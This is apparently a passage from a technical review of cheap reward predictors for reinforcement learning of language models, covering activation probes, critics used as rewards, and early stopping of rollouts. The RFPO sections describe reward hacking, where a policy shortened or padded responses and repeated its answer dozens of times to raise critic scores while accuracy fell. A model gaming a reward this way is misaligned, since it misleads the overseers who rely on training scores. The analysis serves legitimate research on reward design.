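| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

The 1.7B model's written verdicts were far too generous. They wrongly approved 34 per cent of test decisions and wrongly rejected 4 per cent. For example, one question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the answer was a single line about hydrogen fusing into helium. One criterion required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy. The model wrote that the answer met this criterion, but GPT-4o and the probe both disagreed. The probe matched GPT-4o on 84 per cent of decisions, compared with 59 per cent for the written verdicts. On 8 per cent of decisions, however, the probe was wrong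 and the written verdict was right.

Xie and colleagues conclude that small models' activations contain useful judgements that the models fail to express in writing. However, their comparison somewhat favours the probe. They trained the probe on 1,000 labelled questions and the untuned model on none. They also used the development set to choose the probe's cut-off but fixed the cut-off for the Yes/No margin at zero, so a model that leaned towards "Yes" would score badly even if it ranked the answers correctly. The written judge also had to answer without reasoning first, although much of larger judges' accuracy comes from such reasoning. Fine-tuning gave the written judge the same labels, but it was trained to give all of a rubric's verdicts at once and tested on giving one at a time.

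On their second dataset, PointRubric, fine-tuning beat the probe only at the 1.7B size, where the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were right on 90.2 per cent of criteria, counted by weight, compared with 87.5 for the probe. The confidence intervals do not overlap. Every PointRubric prompt has six criteria, which may make the format easier to learn. The probe won at 0.6B, 4B and 8B, and fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score from 88.8 to 84.6. PointRubric is also an easier test, because GPT-4o wrote one answer per prompt to satisfy every criterion and another to fail, and Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts where GPT-4o's own grades confirmed this.

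The probe needs very little data. It reached 0.805 on the science set with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. The 100 questions don't include the 200 labelled questions used to choose the layer and the cut-off, but the labels for all 300 cost only about $3.

The appendix reports that a probe on the first of the model's 28 layers already reached 0.738, compared with about 0.84 for the best layers, which makes the high agreement look less impressive. One layer can't do much to assess whether an explanation of fusion is complete, so a good part of the agreement must come from shallower cues, such as length, layout or the wording of the criterion. The source of the answer could be another cue, since half the answers came from the dataset and half from Qwen3-4B.

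Xie and colleagues tested the same probe on a larger set that added other models' answers to the test questions, from Mistral and OLMo. Agreement fell from 84 to 75 per cent. Half of the larger set consists of the original answers, so agreement on the new ones must have been about 65 per cent. The written verdicts also got worse, which suggests that the new answers were harder to judge. Still, a drop of nearly 20 points is a concern for reinforcement learning, where the model writing the answers changes at every step. Performance fell less when the subject changed. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.

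### Training a policy on the probe's scores

For the reinforcement learning experiment, Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training. They ran GRPO for 800 steps, with eight science prompts per step and four responses to each, and varied only the judge. GPT-4o then graded each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts. The last two columns show the average reward from the training judge and the standard deviation of that reward within a group, based on eight groups of rollouts at the final step.

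| Judge used in training | GPT-4o's score for the policy | 95% interval | Judge's own average reward | Spread within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | | |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 | | |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 | | |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 0.706 | 0.102 |

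Training on a probe clearly works, since even the worst probe more than doubled the starting score. It is much less certain whether the 1.7B probe is a better judge than the 8B model giving written verdicts, because their intervals overlap and each judge trained only one policy.

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on stored answers but trained the worst policy. By the end of training, it gave every rollout a reward of almost exactly 1, which Xie and colleagues say left GRPO little to rank. If the run divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, reward differences of 0.0005 would have become full-sized advantages, and the policy would have kept learning from noise. GPT-4o gave a score of zero to one of the policy's answers, which contained repeated fragments of chat formatting.

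The 1.7B probe's rewards were also well above GPT-4o's scores. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different prompts and GPT-4o seems to have used another scale. (One of its published scores is below zero, which the formula for R cannot produce.)

The 8B judge needed 24.98 hours of judging time, 10.7 times as much as the probe's 2.33 hours. The probe was faster partly because the 8B judge has 4.7 times as many parameters and partly because the probe doesn't have to write anything. The time for the whole run fell by less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because judge calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate its responses.

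GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels and also graded the final policies. This favours the probe, because a policy that learns GPT-4o's quirks through the probe gets credit for them in the final test, whereas the 8B judge was not trained on any GPT-4o labels. Some independent evidence suggests that the probe-trained policy improved. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred its answer on 72 and the untrained model's answer on 6. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with fixed answers, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent, or about ten questions. But both tests compare the policy only with the untrained model. GPT-5 regraded a set of stored answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 85 per cent of the criteria, but it did not grade the policies, so the comparison between the policy that scored 0.643 and the one that scored 0.594 relies on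 GPT-4o's grades alone.

The experiment lacks the most useful comparison, a policy trained directly on GPT-4o's scores, which would have shown how much quality is lost by using the $2.43 probe. At the price Xie and colleagues paid for labels, GPT-4o could have scored all 25,600 rollouts from the run for about $124.

### Using activations that already exist

Xie and colleagues' probe requires running a language model over every pair of response and criterion. The policy already computes activations for each token as it generates the response, so a predictor that reads those activations needs almost no extra computation.

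Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built such a predictor and called it SWIFT. At each token t, it joins the activations of all the model's layers into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers from it, a reward r_t and a gate g_t between 0 and 1:

r_t = a·h_t + a₀

g_t = σ(b·h_t + b₀)

R = Σ_t g_t r_t / Σ_t g_t

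The gate sets how much each token counts. Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5, and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average of the rewards is 0.5, but the gated average is 1.59. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models Guo and colleagues compared it with have 7 billion or more.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. They tested it with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N solutions and the predictor picks one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.2 per cent with a single attempt and 62.6 per cent when SWIFT chose from 64 attempts. The best ready-made reward model reached 53.4 per cent, and one that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of solutions reached 50.2. On the easier GSM8K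 problems, SWIFT had no advantage, reaching 90.6 per cent compared with 91.0 for the fine-tuned reward model.

SWIFT suits best-of-N sampling because the policy's weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights at every step, so the same text produces different activations later in the run, and the predictor's inputs no longer match those it was trained on. A developer could retrain the predictor during the run or apply it to the activations of a frozen copy of the policy. The frozen copy would need its own pass over every response, which is the extra computation SWIFT was supposed to avoid. There is also little reason to use SWIFT in GRPO on problems with known answers, because a short program can check the answers with almost no computation.

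Another way to reuse activations is to store them. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, proposes running a language model over each response once, saving the resulting vector (its embedding), and training reward models on the saved vectors. A typical reward model of this kind is a three-layer network with under 600,000 parameters. It trained on 10,000 examples in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as a reward model took 79 minutes on a data-centre processor.

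Sun and colleagues compared a small network trained on fixed embeddings with a fine-tuned Gemma, using preferences that another reward model had produced, with varying numbers of errors added. The small network did as well as Gemma on prompts about harmlessness. It did worse on prompts about helpfulness, where Gemma gained more from extra or cleaner labels. The small network compared best with Gemma when labels were few or full of errors. One would expect this, because a predictor that can't change its features is less able to learn mistakes in the labels, though also less able to learn anything the embedding leaves out.

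Stored embeddings are most useful for research on reward models, where many predictors are tested on the same responses. Sun and colleagues estimate that a thorough best-of-500 evaluation takes over 100 GPU-hours with conventional reward models and about a minute with theirs, once the embeddings exist. Storing embeddings helps much less in GRPO because every rollout is new and needs its own embedding.

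### Training a small model from end to end

Training a probe leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but if the model is small enough, it is practical to train them as well. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) does this with ModernBERT, a family of encoders, which read text in both directions at once instead of from left to right. The prompt contains two responses and ends with a sentence that states which is better, with the number of the response left blank. The model fills the blank with 0 or 1.

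The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists, one per column | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| One 400M model for everything | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

Pan's best reasoning model matches a reward model 175 times its size. But Pan warns that the scores aren't directly comparable, because her models see both responses at once, while the official RewardBench procedure scores each response separately. Using the specialists also requires knowing the type of prompt in advance. The single model lost 14.5 points on reasoning, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good generalist either.

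The bigger problem for GRPO is that these models predict a preference instead of a score, so a group of eight responses again needs 28 comparisons. Pan had other uses in mind, such as filtering data and choosing between answers in a deployed system, where a large reward model would keep using compute for as long as people use the system.

### Rubric judges trained on a stronger model's scores

Training a judge that needs less compute saves more when the rubric has more criteria. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) used a checklist-style judge as the reward for an agent that writes research reports. ResearchRubrics, one of the benchmarks the paper used, has 20 to 43 expert-written criteria per task. With that many criteria, a GRPO group of eight reports would need 160 to 344 verdicts.

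Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, describe in detail how to train such a judge on a stronger model's marks. They had a large language model rate written reasoning on five qualities, including whether the steps are coherent and whether they support the answer. The ratings covered 6,000 mathematics and coding problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several versions with deliberate errors. The trained scorer has one output head for each quality, and each head predicts the probability of every mark from 0 to 4. The five predictions combine into

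s = Σ_k w_k Σ_c p_k,c · c/4

where p_k,c is the probability that quality k deserves mark c. A head that gives 10 per cent to a mark of 2, 60 per cent to 3 and 30 per cent to 4 contributes 0.8 times its weight. Another head predicts the overall score directly, and the final score is the average of the two.

Han and colleagues train their scorer to predict the marks, with a Bradley–Terry term in the loss that compares good and flawed reasoning on the same problem. GRPO depends on this kind of comparison, but Xie and colleagues' probe isn't trained on it, because it learns from one criterion at a time. However, the probe takes the text of the criterion as input, so it can mark a rubric that wasn't in its training data, whereas Han and colleagues' scorer can mark only its five qualities.

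They were careful about how much power to give the scorer during training. The policy writes only the reasoning, and a frozen second model, the executor, turns it into an answer. The reward is

0.5 · V + 0.5 · s · u

where V shows whether the answer was correct and u is the change in the executor's success rate when it has the reasoning to work from. If the reasoning makes no difference, u is zero and the scorer has no influence. If the reasoning hurts, a high score makes the reward worse. With u at −0.5, reasoning that the scorer rates 0.9 loses 0.225 points and reasoning it rates 0.2 loses 0.05. So the policy gains nothing by writing impressive reasoning that misleads the executor.

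Compared with training on correctness alone, this reward raised average accuracy in mathematics from 64.7 to 69.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.5 to 72.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The comparison introduces both the scorer and the measured change u at once, so it doesn't show how much the scorer contributed. Measuring u also takes several extra runs of the executor for each piece of reasoning, which uses up some of the computation that the scorer saves.

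### A predictor that learned who wrote the text

A predictor learns any difference that helps it tell good examples from bad ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They wanted to train reward models for image descriptions without human preference labels. Their predictor is a linear head on the activations of a frozen Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text. They train the head on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

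An easy way to get pairs is to treat a person's caption as the better one and the policy's caption for the same image as the worse one. A head trained on these pairs got 36.0 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gets 50. Li and colleagues also had it choose from 16 captions by the same policy, and it did worse than a random choice in all four tests. In one test, 42 per cent of its picks mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37 per cent of random picks.

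The mathematics of the loss explains why. Let P(a) be the probability that a person writes caption a, and Q(a) the probability that the model does. Among comparisons between captions a and b, the share in which a is the human one is

P(a)Q(b) / [P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a)]

Training tries to make the Bradley–Terry probability equal this share. It can do so for all pairs at once only if every caption's score is

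s(a) = log [P(a)/Q(a)] + constant

leaving out a scaling factor. The formula holds exactly for a predictor that can represent any score and for captions drawn independently, so a linear head only approximates it. Nothing in it refers to whether the caption is true. If a turn of phrase appeared in 20 per cent of human captions and 2 per cent of the model's, it would add 2.3 points to a caption's score, however wrong the caption was.

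Models had written both responses in each benchmark comparison, so the head could only favour the one that looked more human, which was usually the worse one. Reversing all its choices would have given 64 per cent accuracy, so its choices were related to quality, but inversely. A developer without any labelled examples would have no way to notice this.

The remedy is to make the two sides differ only in quality. Li and colleagues changed a detail in human captions, such as the colour of a fence, while keeping the author, length and style the same. A head trained on a mixture of such edits got 70.8 per cent with the 2B model. To check that the human captions weren't essential, they also trained a head to prefer the policy's own captions to damaged copies, and it got 68.9 per cent.

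Even these pairs contained an unwanted cue, length, because some of the edits shortened the caption. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, the 2B head scored 99.8 per cent and the 8B head 18.7 per cent. Li and colleagues traced this gap to length, as one head had come to favour short responses and the other long ones, although the recipe was the same.

Xie and colleagues' probe runs less risk of this, because its labels record GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion, not the answer's source. But if the dataset's answers met more or fewer criteria than Qwen3-4B's, recognising the source would have improved the probe's predictions. In GRPO, one policy writes all the responses in a group, so a bonus for the source would cancel out. However, the probe would still score responses on the cues it used to identify the source, which can differ within a group. For example, if the better source also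 wrote longer answers, the probe would still favour the longer of two rollouts.

A direct way to check the probe is to have the expensive evaluator grade several fresh rollouts for each prompt and compare its ranking of them with the probe's. At Xie and colleagues' prices, grading four rollouts for each of 50 prompts with GPT-4o would cost about a dollar.

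## Predicting the outcome of an unfinished response

The predictors in the previous section need complete responses, so the policy must still finish every rollout. Generating long responses can take more than 90 per cent of the time in a training step, according to measurements cited in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. A predictor that can predict the outcome of a response halfway through could save some of this time, either by scoring responses that hit a length limit or by stopping responses early.

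### What a critic learns

The usual predictor for unfinished responses is the critic, which PPO trains to supply its baseline. The critic is trained on prefixes, each made up of a prompt and the first t tokens of a response. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no discounting, the target for every prefix of a response is the reward the whole response earned.

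No single prediction can match all the targets, because the policy may finish the same prefix in different ways. If it would reach a correct answer from some prefix 30 per cent of the time, a critic that predicts v has an expected squared error of

0.3(1 − v)² + 0.7v²

which is smallest at v = 0.3. The same reasoning works for any other success rate, so a well-trained critic V comes close to

V(x, y₁…y_t) ≈ P(final answer correct | x, y₁…y_t)

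Discounting would break this link because each remaining token shrinks the target. With a discount factor of 0.999, a prefix that is certain to succeed but has 1,000 tokens left gets a target of only 0.37. The link also requires the targets to be real outcomes, whereas many versions of PPO blend in the critic's later predictions.

The probability depends on the policy that writes the rest of the response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example with two prefixes. After the first, a model is equally likely to write a response worth 6 points or one worth −6. After the second, it always writes one worth 4. The first prefix can lead to the best response, but its expected score is 0, so a critic would score the second higher. Rashid and colleagues consider this a defect. They want to steer a frozen model towards the best response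 available, so they value a prefix by its best continuation. The expected score suits policy training better because it is the average reward the policy would actually get, but it changes whenever the policy gets better at completing responses.

An ordinary reward model can't replace a critic because it learns only from complete responses. Its training doesn't determine how it scores unfinished ones, and Rashid and colleagues warn that these scores can be arbitrary.

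### Easy problems and good attempts

A critic can predict outcomes well and still be unable to tell a good attempt from a bad one. The standard measure of its predictions is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

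Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. A critic gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The critic ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an overall AUC of 0.90. Within each problem, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. This critic would be useless as a reward for GRPO because all the responses in a group would get the same score.

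*Unlocking the Critic* measured both kinds of AUC for a critic trained on mathematics. It took eight responses to each of 128 problems, cut them off at various lengths, and compared the critic's scores with whether the full response was correct.

| Tokens read | AUC overall | AUC within a problem | Responses already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.4% |
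| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 14% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 62% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 76% |

After 256 tokens, the critic can already identify the hard problems but can barely predict which attempt will succeed. A predictor might identify the hard problems as well from the prompt alone, as the next section discusses. By the time the critic can rank attempts at the same problem well, most of them have finished. Among the responses still running at 4,096 tokens, the AUC within a problem was also 0.84, so the critic isn't relying only on finished answers. However, only 46 problems had both correct and incorrect attempts, and only 30 of those contributed to this figure.

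A larger test used 512 problems with 32 attempts each, repeated for ten versions of the policy. The AUC within a problem rose from 0.765 for a critic with 100 steps of training to 0.842 for one with 900. Ranking attempts by length, with the shortest first, gave 0.583. These figures include attempts that ran out of tokens, which are rarely correct and so are easy to rank below the others. On finished attempts only, the best critic's AUC was 0.757, meaning it scores a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem about three times in four.

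### A frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* proposes Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), which uses such a critic as the reward. The name refers to the last stage of training, which needs no outside reward. The earlier stages need a great many:

1. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary PPO for 800 steps. A program checked the answers of all 563,200 rollouts. They kept the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800.
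2. They froze the critic.
3. They took 512 rollouts from the policy, with verifier labels, and used them to fit a correction for length and a threshold.
4. They trained the policy for at least 300 more steps, using the critic's verdicts as rewards.

The length correction is needed because the critic scores long responses too low. Long responses are more often wrong, so lower scores for them are partly justified. But even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. To isolate this bias, the researchers sorted the 512 rollouts into ten groups by length. In each group, they measured how far the average score of correct responses was from the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect ones, and took the mean of the two differences. This is the correction b(ℓ) for responses of length ℓ. With v as the critic's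 score at the last token, the reward is

r = 1 if v − b(ℓ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose correct responses in one of the longer groups score 0.10 below the average for correct responses, and incorrect ones score 0.04 below the average for incorrect responses. Then b is −0.07, and a response with a score of 0.47 counts as 0.54. The threshold τ was 0.5215, so this response would get the reward only because of the correction. The researchers chose τ so that the share of rollouts with a reward of 1 matched the verifier's 53.5 per cent.

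The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4 per cent of the 512 rollouts. That figure probably overstates the reward's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the correction and the threshold to the same rollouts. It also pools all the problems, so it partly reflects the critic's ability to identify hard problems.

The frozen critic also serves as PPO's baseline. Each token's advantage is the reward minus the critic's estimate at that point, whereas GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage. For example, if the response earns a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate is 0.5 early on and 0.8 after the policy finds the right method, the early tokens get an advantage of 0.5 and the later ones 0.2.

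### Why the reward is binary

The researchers first used the raw score as the reward, because reducing it to 0 or 1 discards information. The policy learned to write shorter responses, which scored higher, and its responses shrank by 73 per cent within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the true solve rate to 0.70 above it, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points, and by 32 points after 230 steps. This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises while quality does not. A later section covers it in general.

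Correcting for length without a threshold also failed. The researchers compared four versions of the correction. They measured the strength of each as its variation within a group divided by the gap between correct and incorrect scores. The last two columns give accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2 per cent.

| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
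|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy was rewarded for writing less when there was no correction and for writing more when the correction was strong, because the correction adds points to long responses. In the last run, accuracy reached 29.2 per cent, above the best of 25.0 per cent for PPO with verifier labels, and then fell below its starting level. By step 250, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice, and 91 per cent of responses never finished their reasoning. The decline did not show up in two common warning signs. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, hardly changed, and the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true solve rate.

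A binary reward removes most of the incentive to adjust length. Suppose a correct response has a corrected score of 0.80, and cutting a few sentences would raise it to 0.85. The cut would increase a continuous reward by 0.05, but a binary reward would be 1 either way. Changing the length increases a binary reward only for responses close to the threshold, where it can turn a 0 into a 1.

The threshold isn't enough without the correction. In a run that rewarded every raw score above 0.6, responses still became 20 per cent shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. With both the threshold and the correction, average length stayed within 13 per cent of its starting value for more than 300 steps in all three runs.

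Some exploitation continued even then. The share of responses with a reward of 1 exceeded the true solve rate by at most one percentage point at the start of training, but by about five points at step 300. The critic still ranked responses as well as before, so the threshold had become too lenient for the new policy. When the verifier supplied the reward for a random half of the rollouts, the gap at the end of training was 1.3 points.

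### How well the label-free policy did

RFPO and PPO with verifier labels were compared from the same starting policy, which already averaged 40.0 per cent on four tests after 700 steps of training with labels. After 300 more steps with a limit of 5,120 tokens, the RFPO policy averaged 41.1 and the PPO policy 41.8. The researchers conclude that the two perform on par, but the high starting score left little to gain. On the training problems, where the differences are less noisy, PPO raised the solve rate by 3.6 points and RFPO by one or two.

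The same caution applies to the claim that the critic can score unfinished responses. In this experiment, the researchers lowered the token limit to 4,096, which cut off about half of RFPO's rollouts, and refitted the correction and the threshold. They allowed 12,288 tokens in validation. The scores are averages over the whole run on two sets of competition problems.

| Method | Token limit in training | Average accuracy | GPU-hours for 300 steps |
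|---|---|---|---|
| RFPO | 4,096 | 47.6 | 264 |
| PPO with labels | 4,096 | 46.6 | 327 |
| PPO with labels | 5,120 | 48.3 | 388 |

RFPO did better than PPO under the same limit and used 19 per cent fewer GPU-hours. But the starting policy's published scores on the two sets average 47.4, so RFPO roughly kept its initial accuracy and PPO lost a little. A likely reason is that the verifier fails nearly every response that runs out of tokens, including those on the way to a correct answer, which trains the policy to write less. PPO's responses did become shorter than RFPO's. With only one run per method, a difference of one point could also be chance.

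RFPO used fewer GPU-hours than PPO, even though it spent more time on generation, because it didn't have to train a critic, which took PPO 134 seconds per step. GRPO doesn't train a critic either, and the researchers ran no GRPO baseline with verifier labels, so RFPO's advantage over GRPO, the more common method, is unknown.

A lower token limit can also make the critic's scores misleading. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1 per cent of responses finished, and only 21 per cent of the responses that the critic scored above the threshold were correct. Yet when the researchers cut long responses to 1,024 tokens, 88 per cent of the high-scoring ones were correct. The difference seems to arise because a critic trained under generous limits predicts whether the policy would succeed if it kept writing. That prediction is useful for a long response cut short for the test, but not for one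 that really ends at 1,024 tokens.

They also trained a policy under this 1,024-token limit. Its solve rate on the training problems rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, while its validation accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent. It had apparently learned to give short answers and lost some of its ability to reason at length. The training solve rate alone would have suggested steady progress, even though it came from the verifier and not from the critic. The researchers blame the limit for the failure, but this run also used the raw critic score, with no correction or threshold, and the raw score had already ruined a policy that was allowed 8,192 tokens.

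RFPO's savings must be weighed against the labels and compute used in pretraining. An ordinary PPO run of 300 steps uses 307,200 verifier labels, so it takes two label-free runs to save more than the 563,200 labels that trained the critic. Preparation took 939 GPU-hours including validation, and RFPO saved 107 GPU-hours per run under the 5,120-token limit, so recovering the preparation time takes nine runs if all of it is attributed to the critic. That overstates the critic's share, because the same preparation also produced the starting policy that PPO used.

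The cost of labels hardly matters for mathematics, where a program supplies them almost free, but it would matter with an expensive evaluator. At the price Xie and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's verdicts, labelling the pretraining rollouts would cost about $2,700, over a thousand times as much as the labels for their probe. A critic needs so many labels partly because it learns from a single 0 or 1 at the end of each response, which doesn't indicate where an attempt went wrong.

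### Stopping a rollout early

RFPO lets every response run until it finishes or hits the limit. A more ambitious use of prediction is to stop a rollout as soon as its outcome looks certain. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) does this for agents with a predictor called Precog-RM.

A frozen text encoder turns each of the agent's actions, and each reply from its environment, into a vector. A small transformer condenses the sequence of vectors into one that represents the whole rollout. To judge a rollout, Precog-RM needs a few earlier ones from the same task with known outcomes. It averages the vectors of the successful ones and those of the failed ones, and measures the distance from the new rollout to each average:

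P(success) = σ(d_fail − d_success)

If the new rollout is 1 unit from the average success and 3 units from the average failure, its estimated chance of success is σ(3 − 1), or 0.88. Training on many tasks adjusts the transformer so that successes and failures end up far apart. Predicting outcomes on a new task then requires labelled examples but no further training.

Given four successes and four failures as examples, Precog-RM reached an AUC of 0.918 on complete rollouts from τ²-Bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests. The AUC was computed within each task and then averaged, so knowing which tasks are hard doesn't raise it. Precog-RM also worked on rollouts from language models absent from its training. It did not transfer to other kinds of task. On τ²-Bench, versions trained only on other benchmarks did worse than the same network with random weights.

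For early stopping, Gill and colleagues trained a version on prefixes and set a confidence threshold θ. A rollout stops with a reward of 1 when its estimated chance of success rises above θ, or with a reward of 0 when that estimate falls below 1 − θ. All other rollouts run to the end and get their true reward.

At a confidence threshold of θ = 0.9, 45 per cent of τ²-Bench rollouts stopped early, which reduced the number of steps by 20 per cent, and 84 per cent of the predictions were right. At θ = 0.8, the reduction roughly doubled and accuracy fell to 74 per cent. Precog-RM was somewhat overconfident, since a well-calibrated predictor would have been right at least 90 per cent of the time at the higher threshold and at least 80 per cent at the lower one.

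They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, with 16 rollouts per task, 20 tasks per batch and 50 batches. The labelled examples came either from the current run or from rollouts that a larger Qwen model had produced in advance. In two configurations, the first four rollouts in every group always ran to the end. The untrained model solved 20.8 per cent of the test tasks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

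| Source of examples | θ | Rollouts always completed | Compute saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 16 of 16 | – | 35.0 ± 3.6% |
| Current run | 0.8 | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6 ± 2.1% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 4 of 16 | 25.3% | 32.2 ± 2.8% |
| Current run | 0.7 | none | 35.5% | 32.8 ± 6.1% |
| Current run | 0.65 | none | 43.0% | 30.8 ± 3.0% |
| Prepared in advance | 0.8 | none | 47.3% | 31.9 ± 3.7% |
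| Prepared in advance | 0.7 | none | 63.0% | 28.3 ± 3.4% |

Gill and colleagues emphasise the configuration that saved 47.3 per cent of the compute and scored within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO. With three runs each, that is a weak test. The policy kept 78 per cent of the improvement from training, and every configuration that saved more than about a tenth of the compute scored below the baseline. The comparison also gives each method the same number of batches. The 47.3 per cent configuration needs to beat ordinary GRPO run for about 26 batches, which would use the same compute. The saving includes a generous allowance for running the text encoder, but does not account for training Precog-RM or preparing examples in advance.

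With θ = 0.7 and examples from the current run, completing four rollouts per group reduced the saving from 35.5 to 25.3 per cent and didn't raise the average result. The three runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.8 instead of 6.1, but three runs are too few to measure a spread.

It helps to have some true rewards in each group, because one wrong prediction can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all 16 rollouts of a task would fail. With true rewards, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't affect the update. If Precog-RM stops one of them as a predicted success, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16, and the policy learns to imitate a failure. Gill and colleagues tested for bias by replaying completed rollouts, and found that at θ = 0.8 the predicted rewards were too low by only 0.04 on average. The average absolute error was 0.16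 to 0.18, so larger errors in both directions mostly cancelled out in the average, but they don't cancel out in the update.

### Dropping a group of similar attempts

A developer can also stop rollouts early without predicting a reward. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) look for groups whose attempts will all end with the same reward, because such a group provides no training signal for GRPO. When Zhai and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, about 40 per cent of groups were like this.

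Their method compares the eight attempts after ten actions. For each pair of attempts, it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, or roughly one action in ten, the method stops the whole group and leaves it out of the update. The rule doesn't require training a network. Zhai and Wang chose the threshold using 100 groups of completed rollouts, 39 of which had ended with equal rewards. The rule would have stopped 21 groups, 17 of which had equal rewards.

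A mistake does less harm here than with Precog-RM, because stopping the wrong group loses some useful examples but never puts a false reward into the update. However, the saving is smaller, at 10.7 per cent of total time over four pairs of training runs. Accuracy on 50 held-out tasks was 44.0 per cent, compared with 41.5 for ordinary GRPO, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment is also weak evidence that the method does no harm, because ordinary GRPO had improved the model by only two points, or one task in 50.

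Zhai and Wang think the small gain may be real. The training loss is an average over all responses in the batch, and those with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator. Removing some of them made the average gradient 16% larger. They say a developer could get roughly the same effect by raising the learning rate.

Leaving out groups changes which tasks the policy learns from. All four groups that the rule would have wrongly stopped were for simple tasks of finding an object and putting it somewhere. If the rule keeps making the same mistake, the policy will get less training on those tasks than on others.

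### When a late action decides the outcome

In those four groups, the model searched the drawers in the same order in every attempt, so the first ten actions matched. Some attempts later found the object and others failed. The early actions could not have revealed this difference, and no threshold on their similarity would have separated these groups from the ones whose attempts all ended the same way.

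In AgentClinic, an agent interviews a simulated patient, may order tests, and ends with a diagnosis. Gill and colleagues took finished rollouts, removed the diagnosis and had the same model write it again ten times. For the three models in their main experiments, 17 to 34 per cent of interviews produced a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. Those outcomes could not have been predicted with certainty from the interview, so even a perfect predictor would have had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.95. For a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, 3 per cent of interviews produced such a mixture. How early an outcome becomes predictable therefore depends on the policy as well as the task, and can change during training.

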